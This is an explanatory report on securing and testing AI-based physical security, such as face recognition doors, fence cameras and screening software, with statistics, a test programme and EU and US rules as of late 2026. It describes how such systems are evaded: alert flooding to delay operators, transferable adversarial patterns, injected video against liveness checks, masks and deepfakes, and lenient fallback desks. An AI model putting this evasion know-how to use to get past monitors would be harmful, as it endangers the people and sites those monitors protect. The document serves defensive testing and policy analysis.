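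Some sites produce more alerts than their operators can handle, even when nobody is attacking them. With 200 cameras that each raise two false alerts an hour, the control room gets 400 alerts an hour. An operator who clears one a minute handles 60 an hour, so the site would need seven operators to keep up. A single operator who picks alerts at random reviews 15% of them. If the operator works through them in order, an alert that arrives one hour into the shift waits behind 340 others, which take more than five and a half hours to clear.

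Trouble starts well before the operator reaches that limit. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per hour, and one operator clears *c* per hour on average, with handling times that vary, the standard formula for such a queue gives

average time until an alert is cleared = 1 / (c − a) hours

If better software cuts false alerts to one per camera every five hours, or 40 an hour in total, the average time is 1/20 of an hour, or three minutes. An attacker who adds 15 alerts an hour raises it to 12 minutes, and one who adds 19 raises it to an hour. The operator is still keeping up, so nobody may notice the attack, but the delay is now long enough for an intruder who needs ten minutes to reach a building.

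Grouping repeated alerts from one camera into a single item prevents a flood from that camera, but it also helps hide an intruder there, because the real alert joins the group. A site should therefore treat a sudden rise in alerts from one camera as a reason to send a patrol. It can also rank alerts confirmed by a fence sensor above those from video alone.

### Guards fail too

A fair comparison has to include the weaknesses that automation removes. Guards get tired, take bribes and let in people they think they know. They are also poor at matching strangers to photographs. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and more experienced officers did no better.

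Face recognition systems commonly run at a false match rate of 0.1% or lower. The two figures were measured on different faces under different conditions, but the gap is large enough that the machine is almost certainly better at this one task. DHS also argues that automated matching reduces human error and takes only seconds at a TSA checkpoint, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*.

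Software can also refuse a dismissed employee at every door within a minute, while paper lists at six gates may take a day to replace, but only if somebody updates the system. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, November 2026) described auditors' findings at about 20 US airports, where some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices. A face recognition door would have identified these workers correctly and let them in. Cameras also don't eliminate the risk of bribery, because someone can still bribe the administrator of their database.

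The choice between a guard and an automated door depends on numbers that few sites have. Suppose ten impostors a year try an entrance. A guard who accepts 14% of them admits 1.4 a year on average, and a door that accepts 2% admits 0.2. Suppose also that the door's new network brings a 5% yearly chance of a compromise that lets in ten people. That adds 0.5 a year, for a total of 0.7, so the door is better. If the chance of a compromise were 20%, the total would be 2.2 and the guard would be better. All the inputs except the 14% are invented. A nuclear plant might also fear one coordinated entry by ten people far more than ten separate entries, which these averages count as equal.

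The public record lacks these inputs even for the largest users. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not evaluate how much face recognition contributes to security at TSA checkpoints because TSA had no count of impostors caught and no estimate of those missed, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. Accuracy on honest travellers doesn't measure how often the system catches impostors.

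The inspector general has run covert tests of the face recognition and identification equipment, but Bureaucracy Times reports that the results are classified. DHS let only 13 people see another finding from covert checkpoint tests, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. An older round of tests, described in Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening*, found weaknesses in both the equipment and the officers' work. There are good reasons to keep the methods secret, but publishing only the overall miss rates, a year or two late, would reveal much less and let others compare people with machines.

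A site can collect some of this evidence itself. Testers would try the same methods, such as using a borrowed badge or sending a lookalike, against guards alone and against the automated door alone. They would make these attempts in random order and at all hours, so that the results reflect the guards' fatigue. If the true miss rates are 14% and 2%, about 80 attempts under each arrangement would usually show the difference. Distinguishing 2% from 1% would take about 2,300 attempts under each.

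Break-ins through the network are too rare to measure this way. If 100 comparable sites ran for a year without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3% a year. For a better estimate, many owners would have to pool their incident reports, including incidents that suppliers and customers now have little reason to publish.

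## Combining safeguards and testing a whole installation

An intruder at a well-protected site has to get past several checks, such as a fence camera, a card reader, a face match and a guard. The owner needs to know how often an intruder would get past all of them, which can't be worked out from each product's miss rate alone.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a fence camera and a door camera each miss 10% of attacks, and an intruder has to get past both. The chance of success is

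P(both miss) = P(fence misses) × P(door misses an attack that beat the fence)

If a fence camera and a door camera each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, the door misses 10% of the attacks that beat the fence, so 1% get past both. If half the attacks that beat the fence also beat the door, 5% get past both. That is five times as many intruders, although the supplier's brochure would give the same 90% rate for each camera in either case. If every attack that beats the fence also beats the door, the door camera adds nothing and 10% get past both.

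Two checks can fail together even if neither influences the other. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are skilled, and each camera misses 2% of the crude attacks and 82% of the skilled ones. Each camera then misses 10% overall, as before. Even if the cameras fail independently within each group, both miss 67% of the skilled attacks and 6.8% of all attacks, rather than the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Owners should therefore calculate the combined miss rate separately for each kind of attack and plan for the worst one they consider realistic.

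False alarms also accumulate. If four checks each independently stop 2% of genuine staff by mistake, about 8% of staff are stopped at least once, or 39 people in a shift of 500. A fourth check that misses the same attacks as the third adds little protection but still adds most of its false alarms.

Multiplying the success rates works only if an intruder has to pass every check. If a door opens to either a face or a card, the attacker can choose which reader to attack. If attacks on the face reader succeed 2% of the time and attacks on the card reader 10%, the attacker will try the card, and trying both raises the chance of getting in to nearly 12%.

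### Which checks fail together

Two checks tend to fail together when one artefact, one stolen password or one dishonest employee can defeat both.

| Pair of checks | Do they fail together? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two face recognition models trained on the same data | Often | A pattern optimised on one may work on the other |
| Face matching and liveness detection on one video feed | Often | One injected video can satisfy both |
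| Two cameras on one server | Yes, if the attacker controls the server | One administrator account can replace both pictures |
| Face and card | Seldom, for an outsider | A copy of the face doesn't produce the card |
| Camera and physical search | Seldom | Deceiving the camera doesn't change what a searcher finds |

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that researchers have found single patterns that mislead a model on most images and also work on models with different architectures.

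The two favourable rows have exceptions. An employee can lend an intruder a card, and a corrupt badge office can issue the card and enrol the intruder's face. A physical search is a separate layer only if it doesn't depend on the camera. If guards search only the people the camera flags, an intruder who deceives the camera also avoids the search.

Safeguards that use different kinds of sensors can still fail together. Vassilev and colleagues report that a model trained on several kinds of data can fail when an attacker alters only one, and that researchers have built attacks that alter several at once. Separate detectors that can each raise an alarm avoid part of this problem.

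An owner can measure the overlap by collecting attacks that beat one check and trying them on the other. Suppose 20 of 200 attacks beat the fence camera, and ten of those also beat the door camera. The estimated overlap is 50%. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval is 27% to 73%, which still excludes the 10% expected if the two checks failed independently.

### When the system is unsure or switched off

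Every automated check needs a rule for cases it cannot decide and for times when it doesn't work. For a door, the rule can be to let everyone through (fail open), let nobody through (fail closed), or have staff decide.

People must be able to get out in a fire, but a lock can release from the inside and stay shut from the outside. Failing closed in this way suits a storeroom, but at the main entrance of a power plant it could keep out the next shift of operators, so that entrance needs a staffed fallback.

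The fallback can easily become the weakest way in. Suppose a face recognition door wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors and sends everyone it rejects to a guard. Nearly every impostor then reaches the guard. If the guard accepts 14% of them, the rate at which Australian passport officers accepted photographs of somebody else, the combined rate is

0.1% + 99.9% × 14% ≈ 14%

The face recognition door saves the guard's time, but it makes an impostor's task much harder only if the guard treats a rejection as a warning and checks something other than the face. The guard could, for example, ask for a card and PIN or call the person's supervisor.

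Some systems have two thresholds, one for a clear match and a lower one for a clear mismatch, and refer only the scores in between to staff. This allows a stricter check for clear mismatches than for doubtful ones. An attacker may still aim for the middle band, or claim that the camera is faulty, if the staff who handle such cases are known to be lenient, so testers should try both.

A complete outage is harder to handle than individual rejections. A guard who usually sees ten rejected employees a morning may suddenly face 500. The site can prepare by having extra staff on call, closing minor entrances and rehearsing the switch to manual checks. Guards also need a copy of the staff photographs that an attacker on the network cannot alter.

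An outage may be part of an attack, so before returning to automatic operation, the owner should compare the thresholds, enrolled faces and model version with a trusted record. Temporary overrides should expire automatically, or a door unlocked for an afternoon's repair may stay unlocked for months.

### How much people catch

Human review adds the most protection when people can easily see what the software misses, such as a person in a patterned shirt. It adds much less against morphs and lookalikes, which people also misjudge.

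An owner needs to know how often staff catch what the software misses, which may differ from how well they do on ordinary cases. An impostor who looks enough like an employee to fool the matcher is probably harder than average for a guard to spot too. The X-ray experiment by Huegli and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, because it shows how screeners did on explosives that the software had left unmarked. They found at least 60% of them.

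Which cases a system refers to people also matters. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector sent the images it was unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to mislead it. The analysts could not catch altered images that the detector confidently cleared, because they never saw them. A site that refers cases the same way should also send its reviewers a random sample of confident decisions.

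If people and software inspect the same bags without seeing each other's answers, their results can be used to estimate how many prohibited items both missed. Suppose the software finds 80 items, people find 60, and 48 of these are found by both. If they miss items independently, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together they found 92, so both missed about eight. If they tend to miss the same items, the true total is higher, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. Planted test items give a more reliable estimate because the tester knows how many there are.

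This method requires people to decide before they see the software's result. A guard who sees "match" first may look for reasons to agree.

### A test programme

A test should start from a written threat model, a description of who might attack, how and why. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. An entry for a power plant might read: "A contractor with a valid card for the outer gate wants to enter the control room as somebody else. They can spend ten minutes at an unattended door and know the make of the camera but not the model." The owner also has to define what counts as a successful defence. If guards need six minutes to arrive, an alarm that goes off two minutes before the intruder reaches the room comes too late.

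The supplier should not know the test attacks in advance, or it could train the detector on them. The testers should make some of the attacks themselves and keep part of the collection for later tests. They should also know how the defences work, so that they can adapt their attacks to them. One research team described by Vassilev and colleagues defeated 13 published defences this way.

Testing on stored images is quick and repeatable, but it leaves out the site's lighting, the door, the guards and the fallback procedures. Testing on site covers all of these but allows far fewer attempts. A sensible programme uses stored images to compare products and software versions, and site tests to test the whole installation. Covert tests at a site with armed guards also need a controller who can stop the exercise at once.

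If every test ends at the first alarm, the later checks get very little testing. Suppose a fence camera stops 285 of 300 attempts. Only 15 then reach the door, and even if the door check stops all of them, its true miss rate on such attacks could be as high as 18%. The controller can instead record the alarm at the fence and let some testers continue. Their attempts measure how well the door check works on its own, while the 15 that got past the camera show whether the two checks fail together. The report should give these two sets of results separately.

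Each new model version needs a retest, even if the supplier reports the same accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 20 of 1,000 stored attacks, with only five in common. Then 15 attacks that the old version caught get past the new one. The retest, like the search for backdoors, should use the version installed on the device, since Vassilev and colleagues note that compression can also weaken a model against adversarial examples.

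### What no successes in 300 attempts proves

Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a small rate can easily produce no successes in 300 tries. If the rate is p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". For 300 attempts the limit is 3/300, or 1%. A system that lets in 1% of attacks would stop all 300 about one time in 20, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the testers would need 3,000 attempts without a success, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

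The limit rises quickly once some attempts succeed.

| Successes in 300 attempts | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Test attempts are often not independent. Ten presentations of each of 30 masks make 300 attempts, but a mask that fails once will probably fail again. A standard correction for attempts made in groups of m is

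effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between attempts with the same mask, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Testers with limited time therefore learn more from making additional masks than from showing the same ones again.

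Repeating a whole test until the product passes also gives misleading results. A product that lets in 1% of attacks has a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts. If the supplier runs three such tests and reports only the best, the chance that the reported result is perfect rises to about 75%. A purchase contract should therefore require the results of every test.

Even with perfect statistics, the limit applies only to the attacks tested. Three hundred failed attempts with masks don't show whether an attacker could get in by editing the staff database.

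### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific legal text on such attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which must perform consistently throughout their life, cope with errors and faults, and resist outsiders who try to alter how they work. Backup or fail-safe plans are listed as one way to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, defences must cover poisoned training data, tampered model components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential data. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no maximum miss rate.

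These requirements do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain biometric and critical infrastructure systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

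Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month.

Many systems in a secure building fall outside the high-risk category. The table is based on examples from the European Commission's *Biometrics* and *Critical Infrastructure* pages. The infrastructure examples refer to guidelines still in draft.

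| System | Classification in the Commission's examples |
|---|---|
| Face recognition that admits staff to secure areas, including at critical electricity sites | Not high-risk |
| Identifying people from CCTV without their active involvement | High-risk |
| Stadium entrance where people step up to a camera that checks for banned visitors | Not high-risk |
| Cameras and radar that directly protect the perimeter of critical infrastructure | High-risk |
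| Patrol robot in a heating plant that can only detect problems | Not high-risk |

A power station could therefore have a fence camera that must meet Article 15 and a face recognition door that need not. This difference makes sense if the main concern is watching people without their cooperation, but a false match at the door may be the greater security risk. The distinction between the fence camera and the robot is also hard to apply. The Commission exempts the robot because it only detects and cannot intervene, but many fence cameras also only raise an alarm.

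Airport equipment is regulated separately. The European Commission's *Article 102* text requires officials writing new technical rules for AI-based aviation security equipment to ensure that the Act's high-risk requirements are "taken into account". That duty has applied since July 2026, but it does not set a test for scanners already in use. The amended Act, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), also leaves national security powers with member states, which could matter for sensitive sites.

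In the United States, NIST's taxonomy is voluntary. It gives owners and suppliers a common vocabulary and describes defences and their limits, but by design it does not recommend how much risk to accept. In it, Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for any input that misleads a finished model, so the term includes impersonation as well as hiding.

NIST is also writing more practical guidance. In January 2026 it held a workshop on a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. For the same workshop, NIST (2026) issued an outline of security controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, which includes face matchers and object detectors.

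### Guidance for nuclear sites

The consequences of a missed intruder are unusually severe at a site with nuclear material. According to VCDNP (2025), a Vienna research centre on disarmament and non-proliferation, access to the material is generally considered the main obstacle for a group that wants to build a crude nuclear device. Such sites also have armed guards and fortified barriers, and a camera's mistake does not weaken the barriers.

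Eggers and Sample (2020), at Idaho National Laboratory, list face recognition for physical protection as a use of AI in nuclear security and call for building safeguards into such applications. Baweja and colleagues list disrupted workflows and a larger attack surface among the risks and call for systematic ways to reduce them. The report of a January 2025 workshop, also from VCDNP (2025), warns that attackers may target AI systems inside nuclear facilities and the supply chain behind them.

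These reports are advisory and do not set licence conditions. The US Office of International Nuclear Security was still working out part of its role in late fiscal year 2025, when it set up a task force that asked 15 experts from national laboratories what the office should do about AI, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026). A detailed official test of AI-based screening may be a long way off. In the meantime, plant operators can add the attacks in their own threat models to the exercises they already run.

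### Should robustness tests be compulsory?

Scott-Hayward (2022), in *Securing AI-based Security Systems*, argues that nobody should accept an AI-based security system without evidence that it has been evaluated against adversarial attacks. She wants standardised tests and considers it unacceptable to omit adversarial training and similar protection, given what researchers know about these weaknesses. Suppliers can withhold bad results, which supports her case.

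Critics can point out that past tests have predicted later attacks poorly. Vassilev and colleagues write that defences often look very strong until someone tries an unforeseen attack. Without reliable benchmarks, results from different papers are also routinely impossible to compare. Scott-Hayward herself warns that strong test examples do not cover entirely new attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and aim to help the people writing its standards and benchmarks.

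Tests may also not use the methods that attackers use. In the phishing case, the 100 altered images relied on simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, not on optimised patterns. ID.me, a US company that checks identities online, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures or videos of others to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. A man later used wigs to get fake driving licences accepted in a $2.5 million fraud.

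This evidence supports testing simple attacks first, but it doesn't justify ignoring optimised ones. The phishing images came only from cases the detector was unsure about, so they would not include an attack optimised well enough to produce a confident wrong answer. The ID.me count includes only attempts the company noticed. Both cases also concern online fraud, where a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker, and an intruder at a nuclear plant might prepare far more carefully.

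A test can be useful without predicting every attack. In the first DHS trial, the worst system let through 88% of attacks that used screens or printouts, which is reason enough to reject it, whatever future attackers might do. Vassilev and colleagues likewise conclude that testing before deployment can prevent many attacks and make others too difficult for some attackers, but that high-stakes uses may need further measures.

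Compulsory tests are therefore well justified for simple attacks, but less so for any fixed list of optimised patterns, because suppliers would soon train their systems against it. A regulator could avoid much of that problem by keeping the test method and required confidence limits the same, but changing the attacks each year and keeping them secret until the test. It would also have to publish the failures and test both the camera and the fallback desk.
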